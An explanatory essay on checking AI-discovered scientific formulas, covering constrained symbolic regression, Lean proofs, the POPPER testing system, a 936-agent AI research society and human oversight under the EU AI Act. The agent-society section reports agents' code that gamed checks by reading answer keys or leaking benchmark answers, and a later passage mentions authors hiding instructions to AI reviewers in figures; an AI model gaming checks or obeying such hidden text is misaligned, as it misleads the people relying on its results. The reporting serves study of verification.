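The axioms may be wrong, so AI Hilbert can drop some of them. In one test, Cory-Wright and colleagues supplied five correct axioms about orbiting bodies and a sixth that neglected the mass of the planet, and allowed the program to use at most five. Given measurements of four binary stars, it left out the incorrect axiom and derived Kepler's third law. In another test, it derived Einstein's formula for the slowing of moving clocks after rejecting an axiom that light picks up speed from its source, as a thrown ball does. However, they had required the program to discard either that axiom or the one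 that contradicts it, so the data only had to determine which of the two to drop.

They also measured how far theory can replace data. With simulated, noise-free orbits, AI Hilbert needed 71 data points to find Kepler's law without any axioms, 46 with four of the five axioms, and none with all five. But a law that follows entirely from known axioms is a consequence of existing science, and a law that overturned the axioms would fail the test. King nevertheless sees AI Descartes and AI Hilbert as examples of the reasoning that future AI scientists will need. For now, AI Hilbert requires theory in polynomial form, and it could not handle problems with more than 15 variables when the proofs were complicated.

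### Newton's gravity from real orbits

Some prior constraints are built into the model's structure, where a reader may overlook them. One example is the rediscovery of Newton's law of gravitation that Cranmer's group described to Quanta. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) to train a neural network to predict each body's acceleration. They then used PySR to find a formula for the part of the network that acted as a force.

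They built Newton's third law into the network, so that any two bodies always exerted equal and opposite forces on each other, but they didn't give it the masses or the gravitational constant. The network then added up the forces on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number, which applies Newton's second law with that number as the mass. They also rotated the data at random during training so that no direction in space would be special. PySR returned the correct formula, in which the force weakens with the square of the distance. When they put this formula back into the model and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

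Lemos and colleagues write that the result "was only possible through the use of inductive biases", meaning built-in assumptions, including Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. The program therefore found the law of gravity with Newton's mechanics already assumed. That is still a success on noisy observations. A transformer trained on orbits without such assumptions built in predicted the orbits well but implied false laws of gravity.

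### PG-SR and gradual tightening

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, combine constraints with a language model that proposes the formulas. They want to avoid what they call pseudo-equations. By their definition, a formula f is a pseudo-equation when

R̂(f) ≈ 0 but R(f) ≫ 0

where R̂ is its average error on the training data and R is its expected error on all data from the same source. They describe a large R as a violation of scientific principles, but the two can come apart. If every reading comes from the first five minutes, T = 90 − 3t has a small R and still breaks a known law.

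Their system, PG-SR, checks each formula with a short program. A language model first lists properties that the answer should have. Experts compare the list with patterns in the data and remove what doesn't hold up, and the language model turns the rest into code. For the growth of *E. coli* bacteria, the rules include these:

- Growth is zero when there are no bacteria.
- Growth is not positive at lethal temperatures or acidity, such as above 100 °C or below pH 1.
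- Growth has a single peak as temperature changes, and a single peak as acidity changes.
- Growth drops more steeply on the hot side of the peak than on the cold side.

In a warm-up stage, the language model proposes formulas from a statistical summary of the data. During the main evolutionary search that follows, it occasionally analyzes the errors of the best formulas and proposes corrections.

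Xiao and colleagues had the same difficulty as Fox and colleagues with outright rejection, and their solution is to increase the penalty as the search goes on. A formula that meets the constraints scores between 0.4 and 1.6, depending on how well it fits compared with others in its group. One that breaks them gets

σ·(the score it would otherwise have) − δ

At the start σ is 1 and δ is 0, so there is no penalty. By the end σ has fallen to 0 and δ has risen to 1.2. Most of the change comes late, as the published settings show:

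| Share of the search completed | Highest possible score for a formula that breaks a constraint |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 |
| 50% | 1.28 |
| 75% | 0.62 |
| 100% | −1.20 |

Halfway through the search, a formula that breaks the rules can still score higher than most of those that obey them. After about 80% of the search, every formula that breaks the rules scores below every formula that obeys them.

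Xiao and colleagues compared errors in predicting *E. coli* growth inside and outside the range of the training data. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| Program | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| GP-GOMEA (genetic programming) | 0.37 | 45 |
| PySR | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| LLM-SR with Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0046 | 0.022 |
| PG-SR with Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0012 | 0.0034 |
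| PG-SR with GPT-4o-mini | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |

GP-GOMEA's error grows more than a hundredfold outside the range, while PG-SR's hardly changes with GPT-4o-mini and roughly triples with Llama-3.3-70B. Both language models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The constraints account for only part of PG-SR's lead, since LLM-SR, which has no constraint checker, also does much better than PySR. When Xiao and colleagues added their checker and penalties to PySR and LLM-SR, both improved outside the range but still did worse than PG-SR.

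The test data came from a growth formula invented for the benchmark, not from real bacteria. PG-SR found a formula with similar behaviour to the original but different functions for temperature and acidity.

### Missing, wrong and weak constraints

PG-SR's results also show that passing every check can be weak evidence that a formula is correct. In one variant, Xiao and colleagues discarded all formulas that broke a constraint. The error inside the range was 0.0013, as good as before, but outside it the error rose to 0.30, nearly 190 times that of the full system. On a chemical reaction problem, the full system returned an expression of nested powers that looks nothing like the true equation. It fits the data, and Xiao and colleagues say it behaves correctly near equilibrium, as the constraints require.

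More rules would exclude more formulas, and engineers have written detailed ones for material laws and for stability. But people can only write rules they have thought of. The formula in which the glaze makes a cup cool faster would pass every check on units, sign and limits. It would even pass a derivability test, because Newton's law allows different cups to have different cooling rates. Constraints mainly exclude physically implausible models, and a spurious model can satisfy them all.

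A wrong constraint does more harm than a missing one because it can exclude the true formula. Often a constraint is correct in one setting and wrong in another. Fox and colleagues point out that loading need not rise with pressure when several gases compete for the same surface. Their rule that the slope must be finite at zero pressure would also reject Freundlich's formula, c₁p^(1/n), which chemists have long used to describe measurements, because its slope there is infinite when n is above 1. Some deep-sea microbes grow above 100 °C, so PG-SR's rule about lethal temperatures would exclude the true growth law for them. Xiao and colleagues' mathematical argument for constraints assumes that the true formula satisfies every one. It also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, so it gives no guarantee about extrapolation.

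Soft constraints reduce this danger, but a good enough fit can outweigh a violation. Suppose we score the two methane formulas with the kind of penalty that Fox and colleagues used in PySR, ignoring length. The first formula, f₁, breaks two of their three rules. If each violation multiplies the error by 1.5, f₁ scores 0.14 and still beats f₂, which scores 0.18. If each violation doubles the error, f₁ scores 0.25 and loses, and the chemistry doesn't determine which penalty is right.

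Xiao and colleagues tested how much wrong constraints harm PG-SR, using the *E. coli* data. They ran it with the full set of rules, with only the correct best temperature and acidity (37 °C and pH 7), with wrong values for both (15 °C and pH 4), and with no rules. The full set gave the lowest error, and the two correct values alone gave part of the benefit. The wrong values made the results worse, but only to about the level of having no rules. Xiao and colleagues credit the gradual tightening of the constraints, which lets the data guide the search before the penalties become severe.

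This is reassuring, but it comes from one experiment on one invented dataset. The explanation is also incomplete, because in the last fifth of the search the penalties should rank the true formula below any that peaks at 15 °C. Someone who trusted the wrong rule would get no warning from the checker, which would approve a formula that peaks at 15 °C and reject the correct one.

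## The case for automated checking

PG-SR tests each formula with a short program, but experts still have to vet the rules for every new subject. Supporters of automated checking want machines to do most of that work too, because people can no longer keep up. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that they cost roughly $2,000 to find. Two months later the company posted 722 mathematics manuscripts in one day, which would take one referee about 14 years to review at a week each.

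*The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bottleneck in the natural sciences. Symbolic regression and language models now produce formulas much faster than experts can determine which ones are meaningful. The team, which includes the lead developers of AI Descartes and AI Hilbert, wants software to take over more of the checking.

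A good verifier also makes a candidate's source unimportant. If a program rejects every invalid proof, a language model can write a hundred bad proofs for each good one and only the good one will be accepted. This already works where candidates are easy to check. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that programs have improved bounds on decades-old mathematical problems by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes extending the idea to communities of thousands of AI agents that review one another's research plans, while a human sets the broad topics and controls the pool of computing power.

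### Verifiers from strongest to weakest

Everything depends on the verifier. The table ranks six kinds by how much else has to be right before a pass means anything.

| Verifier | What it can refute | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Any invalid step in a derivation | A valid proof of the wrong statement, or one from false assumptions |
| Exact calculation | A formula that gives a wrong value at a computed point | Errors at points nobody computed |
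| Simulation | A model that disagrees with the simulator | Errors that the model and the simulator share |
| Rerunning code | A reported number that the code does not produce | Mistakes in the code, which the rerun repeats |
| Statistical test | A pattern that chance could easily produce | A small share of chance patterns, and any number of confounded ones |
| Review by another language model | Contradictions and familiar mistakes in the text | Faults that the text does not show, and those that both models miss |

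In the coffee example, a proof can show that Newton's formula never gives a temperature below room temperature for any positive cooling rate. Calculating the cubic's value at minute 60 can refute it, but checking Newton's formula at a thousand points would confirm it only at those points. A simulation of heat flow could reveal a wrong cooling rate, but if its builder forgot evaporation, it would not catch a formula that also leaves evaporation out.

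Rerunning the code would confirm that the cubic's error on randomly chosen held-out readings is small, which is true but misleading. Published research has the same problem. *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) describes an audit of 110 economics and political science articles. The auditors could reproduce the results of 85% of the articles, but they found substantive coding errors in 26 of the 110. At least nine of those 26 must therefore have been reproducible despite their errors.

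The weaker verifiers can check a wider range of claims. Few scientific claims can be proved, but a language model can review anything. It is also the only one of the six verifiers whose review might raise the question of where the glazed cups stood.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians check proofs by computer with programs such as Lean. An author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's ten August results came with complete Lean proofs. The code did not contain the word "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step.

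A fault in Lean's kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean has had such a bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that users can export a proof and check it with independent software.

The October release was more mixed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts covered 372 of them. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI warned that results without such code might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

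The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expects people to find more errors.

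The withdrawals are only weak evidence for Lean. The same error caused all three withdrawals, and a manuscript picked at random had a 55% chance of having no code. The better argument is that Lean's kernel rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign.

Lean checks the theorem in the code, however, and the paper may claim something else. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem:

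for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false in Lean because the natural numbers there include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as properly written, but no proof of it will compile. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone typed n < 0 instead of n ≥ 3, no natural number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of a theorem that applies to no numbers.

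Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

An expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but some comparisons take much longer. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That is reasonable, because a garbled version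 of such a hard theorem would probably be false and so have no proof.

Machine-checked proof still needs a human reader, but it gives that reader much less to read. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean and warn that a careless one would probably do lasting damage. A proof can also pass a machine check before anyone understands it. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes mathematicians who are organising to extract a readable argument from one such proof. By late October OpenAI was calling its own manuscripts "a form of raw research data". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of three new results.

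### Statistical tests with a bounded error rate

Most scientific hypotheses can be supported by evidence but not proved, and an agent that keeps running tests will eventually find evidence for anything. If an agent runs five independent tests of a false hypothesis, each with a 10% chance of a false positive, and reports only the best result, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of reporting a false positive.

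*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system built to prevent this. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no relationship.

One hypothesis tested was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. Nobody can test this directly in a table of data, so a language model proposes a measurable consequence. For example, if ZAP70 had nothing to do with interleukin-2, its activity should not rise and fall with that of interleukin-2-related genes across the body's tissues. A second model checks that this consequence would follow. A third writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value, the probability of a result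 at least this extreme if there is no relationship.

POPPER then converts each p-value into a number called an e-value:

e = κ·p^(κ−1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values together as the tests come in. To keep the false-positive rate at or below α, it accepts the hypothesis only when the product reaches 1/α. For a rate of 10%, the product must reach 10.

The published totals for ZAP70 match κ = ½, which makes e equal to 1/(2√p). They also imply that the failed third test counted as if its p-value were 1.

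| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity follow that of related genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change its activity also change the pathway's? | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.8 |

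The product passes 10 at the fourth test, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. POPPER keeps the unsuccessful tests in the calculation, and each one halves the product, so the agent cannot inflate the result by discarding them.

The error rate has a limit for the same reason that gamblers cannot expect to profit from a fair game. When there is no relationship, each e-value averages at most 1, so gamblers who start with £1 and multiply it by each e-value in turn will have at most £1 on average, whenever they decide to stop. If more than one in ten of them stopped with £10 or more, the average would be above £1. The chance of the product reaching 10 is therefore at most 10%, however many tests the agent runs.

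The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- If the main hypothesis is false, every consequence that POPPER tests must be false too.
- The agent must choose each test without having seen the data for it, and the p-value must be valid.
- The decision to stop must depend only on the evidence so far.

To meet the second condition, Huang and colleagues showed the agent that designs the tests only the names and descriptions of the columns. They then shuffled columns of real data, which destroys any relationship, and counted how often POPPER still found one. The false-positive rates on three sets of problems were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, close to or below the 10% limit. POPPER accepted about 60% of the true hypotheses. Without the check on whether a consequence follows, the false-positive rates on the two biological sets rose to 34% and 30%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024,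 the rate on one of these sets reached 78%. The mathematical guarantee therefore depends on how well the agent meets its conditions.

Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who did the same task by hand had similar error rates and took almost ten times as long, though nine people are too few to show that the error rates are equal.

Even with a 10% false-positive rate, most of the hypotheses POPPER accepts can be false if few of those it tests are true. Suppose a language model proposes 10,000 hypotheses and 1% of them are true. POPPER would accept about 60 of the 100 true ones and as many as 990 of the false ones, so only about 6% of its accepted hypotheses would be right. A stricter threshold would raise that share but would also make POPPER miss more true hypotheses. Huang and colleagues suggest that future versions control the share of accepted hypotheses that are false.

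Confounding is harder to deal with. Shuffling a column destroys confounded relationships along with real ones, so the shuffled data tested only POPPER's protection against chance. The glazed coffee cups violate the first condition because they cooled faster for a reason other than the glaze, and more readings would only raise the e-values.

### A society of 936 agents

Reviewing a whole study takes more than a p-value. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, reports the largest test so far of agents reviewing other agents' work, which ran for twelve weeks in 2026. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in his newsletter post *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

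The project began in one laboratory and grew to 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, produced 936 studies and posted them, with code and data, to a shared server. Most were experiments on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

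Agents were good at checking numbers. When they recomputed headline findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. They also found serious faults when they read the code. One laboratory's agents had founded a journal, and during a pause in refereeing its agent editor examined the code behind three submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
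- A prompt contained the functions that the language model was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

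Referees that saw only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions described the limitation. Their objections were therefore very weak evidence that the flaw was still there. Another agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The scripts overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

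The agents were also poor at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was none. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in an AI system's ability to improve itself. Many of the agents ran on the same family of language models and shared its blind spots.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) calls the research rigorous but says the agents still need human guidance. On a ten-point scale, two Gemini models scored 202 of the studies about two points higher for rigour than matched human preprints, and slightly lower for novelty. But the models read only the text, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results.

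Other research on language models as reviewers is no more encouraging. Torres describes a benchmark of 357 errors planted in real papers, on which the choice of language model changed the detection rate by 50 percentage points. In another experiment, a single change to the prompt more than quadrupled the number of papers the reviewer accepted. Authors can also cheat by hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports one in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph.

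Automated review is nevertheless cheap. The agents' journal paid $52.65 for 1,408 reviews, or less than four cents each. At that price, it makes sense to use language models to raise objections, as long as a stronger check, such as a script run on the data, is used to determine which objections are right.

### Checking a claim against the world

The main objection to automated checking is that a verifier tests the claim someone has written down, which may not describe the world. Lean can prove that the coffee formula follows from Newton's law of cooling, but not that a particular cup obeys that law. Cornelio and colleagues accept this limit. They conclude that the Lean approach won't carry over to science in general, because the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms (even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity conflict) and because translating a scientific problem into formal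 statements can introduce errors.

Supporters of automation reply that experiments can also verify models, and robots can run experiments. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026), for example, AI agents predicted how quantum spins in diamond would respond to certain microwave pulses, then designed an experiment to test the prediction. The results agreed with it, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had drifted during data collection, so the agents treated the result as inconclusive. They changed the procedure, kept the same criteria for success and ran the experiment again, and this time the result held up.

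The agents gave up a result that favoured them, and a review of the text alone could hardly have led them to do so. But this is one study of one physical system, and the drift was visible only because the procedure included reference measurements. Robotic laboratories can also misinterpret their results, as chemists argued in the case of A-Lab, which makes new materials.

A robot could even solve the problem of the glazed cups by putting glazed and unglazed cups in random places. The draught would then cool both kinds equally on average, and the false effect would disappear even if nobody had thought of the window.

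Time and money limit how many candidates can be tested by experiment. A program can test a million formulas on stored readings in minutes, but in biomedicine, Zitnik writes, each experiment is slow and costly and settles only part of the question, so she expects scientists to go on choosing which ones to run. When there are more candidates than laboratory places, a person or a program has to choose among them. Torres describes a recent protein-design competition in which the organisers used an AI prompt to decide which entries went to the laboratory. If the language model rejected a good design, the experiment that could have revealed the mistake would not be run.

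## The case for expert judgement before a model is used

Many researchers want human validation before anyone relies on a model, and some of them build automated systems themselves. King, who built the robot Adam, and Nathan Kutz, who helped introduce SINDy, are co-authors of *Automating the practice of science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a "paradox of automation", in which human supervisors matter more as a system becomes more efficient. It argues that people step in less often but at more critical moments, because an error affects every later step until someone corrects the system or turns it off. It also grants that the paradox would disappear if automation never failed.

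Bartlett and colleagues, who organised the Royal Society's meeting on symbolic regression in April 2025, report that participants considered mean squared error insufficient for judging a formula and wanted methods that show where users can trust the formula.

### What experts can add

Specialists know many things that nobody has written down. Musslick and colleagues give the example of Alexander Fleming, who could have thrown away a contaminated dish of bacteria as a failed experiment. Instead, he noticed that the mould was killing the bacteria, which led to penicillin. The example shows that an expert can recognise an important result in an apparent failure, but not how often experts miss such results.

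The National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), the proceedings of an American workshop, gives another example. One speaker, Vukosi Marivate, described a study that examined hundreds of attempts to diagnose COVID-19 with machine learning and found that none were reliable. Marivate attributed the failures to AI specialists generally working without radiologists. This explanation is plausible, but the failures alone don't prove that radiologists would have prevented them.

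Experts may also know how the data came about. A doctor who sees a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia may know that the hospital gives pneumonia patients with asthma more intensive care. At the workshop, Benji Maruyama, whose laboratory built a robot that grows carbon nanotubes, listed open problems for automated experiments, including which details of an experiment to record alongside the results and what to do about miscalibrated instruments. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high gives consistent readings, so the error may be hard to detect from the data alone.

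Someone has to decide which errors matter. Suppose a program finds a formula for how long ice keeps a box of vaccines cold. If its prediction is an hour too short, the clinic wastes some ice, but if it is an hour too long, the vaccines spoil. Mean squared error gives both errors the same penalty. A programmer can change the score, but only after someone has decided how much wasted ice is as bad as a spoiled dose. Musslick and colleagues note that many scientific goals are hard to turn into an objective for a machine, and that even the choice between two models can be a matter of preference. They see a stronger case for automation in engineering, where prediction and control may be enough, than in basic science, where people also want to understand the result.

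The last argument concerns responsibility. Deborah Johnson warned the workshop that scientists can deflect blame from themselves by calling an AI system autonomous. Musslick and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the system's creator, its user, or whoever acted on the result should answer for a harmful discovery. Naming a person who must approve the model settles part of that question in advance. That person has a reason to examine the model closely and the authority to reject it, though their approval doesn't make it correct.

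Some of the workshop's advice is now dated. Chitra Sivanandam advised against relying on AI to design experiments or validate mathematics, but AI systems now design experiments and write proofs that Lean can check. Better models may also acquire more of the specialists' skills. The other arguments depend less on how capable the models are. For example, a very good model might request the thermometer's location, but somebody would still have to provide it.

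Experts can also be wrong in ways that automation corrects. Musslick and colleagues mention research on newborn chicks in which automated data collection removed the experimenters' influence and refuted earlier evidence that the chicks could learn statistical patterns. This is a good reason to automate measurements, but it leaves open who should judge the resulting model.

In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) rejects autonomous systems in science altogether. He argues that claims that they save money often leave out the cost of human oversight and of redoing faulty work. He also fears that opaque systems will lead scientists to report outcomes without the uncertainties behind them. But he doesn't want people to spend their time verifying what machines produce, because that makes them an add-on to their own science. He would have AI check human work instead. His essay is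 an opinion piece without measurements. Laboratories also already use autonomous systems, so somebody has to check what those systems produce.

### Six steps from formula to use

The checks that supporters of human validation ask for fit into six steps. To see how they work, suppose a health service has logged 80 deliveries of vaccines in foam boxes, with 1 to 4 kg of ice and outside temperatures between 15 and 30 °C. A symbolic regression program returns

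t = 186·m/T

where t is the number of hours the box stays cold, m is the mass of ice in kilograms, and T is the outside temperature in degrees Celsius. The formula also fits held-out deliveries.

The reviewers begin with units, signs and limits. The units match if the constant 186 is in hour-degrees per kilogram. A physicist can also check its size. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 93 watt-hours of heat, so the formula implies that half a watt leaks into the box for each degree of difference between outside and inside, which is reasonable for foam. With no ice, the formula correctly gives a time of zero. As the outside temperature falls towards 0 °C, the time grows without limit, which is also correct because the ice stops melting. Below 0 °C the formula gives a negative time, so it doesn't apply there.

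The second step is to look for confounders and measurement faults. The reviewers ask whether staff used better boxes on hot days, and learn that all the boxes were the same. They then ask where the thermometer was, and a nurse tells them that staff taped it to the ice. The log therefore shows how long the ice lasted, but the vials, which must stay below 8 °C, may have warmed sooner. The held-out deliveries could not reveal this because they had the same fault.

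Third, the reviewers ask for a prediction in conditions not yet seen. At 40 °C, ten degrees hotter than any delivery so far, the formula predicts 9.3 hours for 2 kg of ice. Before the test, the reviewers write down this prediction and the largest error they would accept, so that nobody can change the standard afterwards.

Fourth, they order a new experiment. Technicians put boxes with 2 kg of ice in heated rooms, with one thermometer on the ice and another among the vials.

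| Outside temperature | Formula | Ice melted after | Vials reached 8 °C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 14.9 hours | 14.7 hours | 13.4 hours |
| 40 °C | 9.3 hours | 9.2 hours | 7.4 hours |

The formula is accurate for the ice, even outside the range of the original data, but its error for the vaccines grows from a tenth to a fifth as the room gets hotter.

In the fifth step the reviewers set the range in which the clinic may use the model. They cut the predicted times by a quarter, which is quicker than searching for a new formula for the vials. That gives 11.2 hours at 25 °C and 7.0 hours at 40 °C, both on the safe side. They approve this rule for 2 kg of ice in this make of box, with the lid shut, between 25 and 40 °C.

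Finally, they record who approved the rule and when, along with the data, the tests, the range and the reason for the cut. If the health service later buys thinner boxes, its staff can see from the record that the approval no longer holds and who to ask about it.

The fault came to light only because someone asked the nurse about the thermometer. Machines could do much of the other work. A constraint checker could catch the negative times, and a robot could run the heated rooms.

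### Approval, supervision and audit

The six steps are a form of approval, in which someone examines each result before anyone uses it. Approval can stop a bad model from causing harm, but the approver may see only the final result. If an AI-scientist system had dropped the twelve deliveries in which the ice melted early without reporting it, the reviewers would have received an equally tidy formula and table.

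Supervision during the work means that a person follows the run and can stop it. Missy Cummings, who chaired the workshop's session on the limits of AI, said it concluded that human scientists need to supervise these systems. A supervisor could notice the twelve missing deliveries before later steps relied on the shortened table. But it is hard for a supervisor to stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong.

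In an audit, someone checks a sample of results that others have already accepted. Suppose 50 of 1,000 approved formulas are faulty and auditors examine 50 at random. They have about a 92% chance of finding at least one faulty formula, but on average they will leave 47 or 48 in use. An audit is therefore better for estimating how often a process fails than for catching each failure. It can also reveal problems that arise after approval, such as a clinic using the vaccine rule with the lid open.

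### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put human oversight into law. Its AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and Article 14 concerns the high-risk ones. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that lets people oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

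- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page also requires organisations that use these systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

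The human oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly supervision. The article requires people to approve each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems as inadequate, because automation bias also depends on design and on the setting in which people work.

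A system can be high-risk because of its area of use, such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit assessment or law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves a product's performance doesn't count. The amendment also moved AI in machinery to separate rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

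Scientific research is not among the listed areas. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. But according to the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, other AI systems remain subject to the Act when researchers use them, and a system that comes out of research must comply once a company puts it on the market. An ordinary chatbot is therefore not exempt when a chemist uses it, though Article 14 would apply only if the system were high-risk.

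In most cases, Article 14 will not require a laboratory to validate a formula it discovers. The article could apply later if a company built the formula into an AI system for a medical device.

Article 14 does not apply yet either. The amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally fall under it only if their design changes significantly. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one standard for high-risk systems has been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

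### When people become the bottleneck

The six steps for the vaccine box might take an expert a week, while a program can return another formula in minutes. Musslick and colleagues expect the same problem at scientific journals, where faster research would overwhelm the reviewers. They suggest, as one possible solution, that journals require a critical evaluation by the human authors with every machine-generated article. This would give the extra work to the people who create it, but authors who want to be published have a reason to judge their own articles favourably.

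Removing people wouldn't always shorten the wait. Lipson told the workshop that physical experiments are the bottleneck. The vaccine box's tests in heated rooms, for example, would take just as long if a robot ran them.

Supporters of human validation can also reply that the effort spent on checking should depend on the risk. Article 14 applies this principle by requiring oversight "commensurate with the risks". At the workshop, Subbarao Kambhampati similarly recommended letting language models produce many ideas and then having experts cull them. Suppose a program returns 1,000 formulas, and all six steps take 40 hours per formula. Checking everything would take one expert about 20 years. If the expert spends ten minutes on the units, signs and limits of each formula, and applies all six steps only to the 20 that could hurt someone, the work takes about half a year.

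This reply is convincing as long as someone can tell which 20 those are. A camper who wants cold drinks can safely use t = 186·m/T after the ten-minute check, because the worst outcome is a warm drink. But nothing in the formula shows how little it has been checked, so someone could unknowingly copy a barely tested formula into the software that schedules vaccine deliveries. The approval record helps only if it stays with the formula. Experts may also lose the skills they need for the important cases if machines handle the rest, a danger that both Johnson and Lipson raised. How reliably experts catch faults even now is an empirical question.

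## Can data alone single out the right equation?

The four views differ first on whether a dataset contains enough information to identify one equation. If it does, a good program needs little else. Otherwise, the missing information has to come from known science, a new experiment or an expert, because a better search can't provide it.

### Coincidence in large searches

A program that compares enough quantities will find patterns in pure noise. Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI can’t replace science* gives the example of a million variables, each of them a list of random numbers. They form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, one pair in 20 will look correlated by chance, which makes 25 billion pairs. Suppose someone tests the survivors on fresh data, and does so five times. The number of pairs that pass all six tests will be about

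5 × 10¹¹ × 0.05⁶ ≈ 7,800

A researcher who saw only one of these pairs, with six successes in a row, would probably believe in it. The article concludes that experts must discard implausible patterns in advance and test the rest, ideally in randomised trials.

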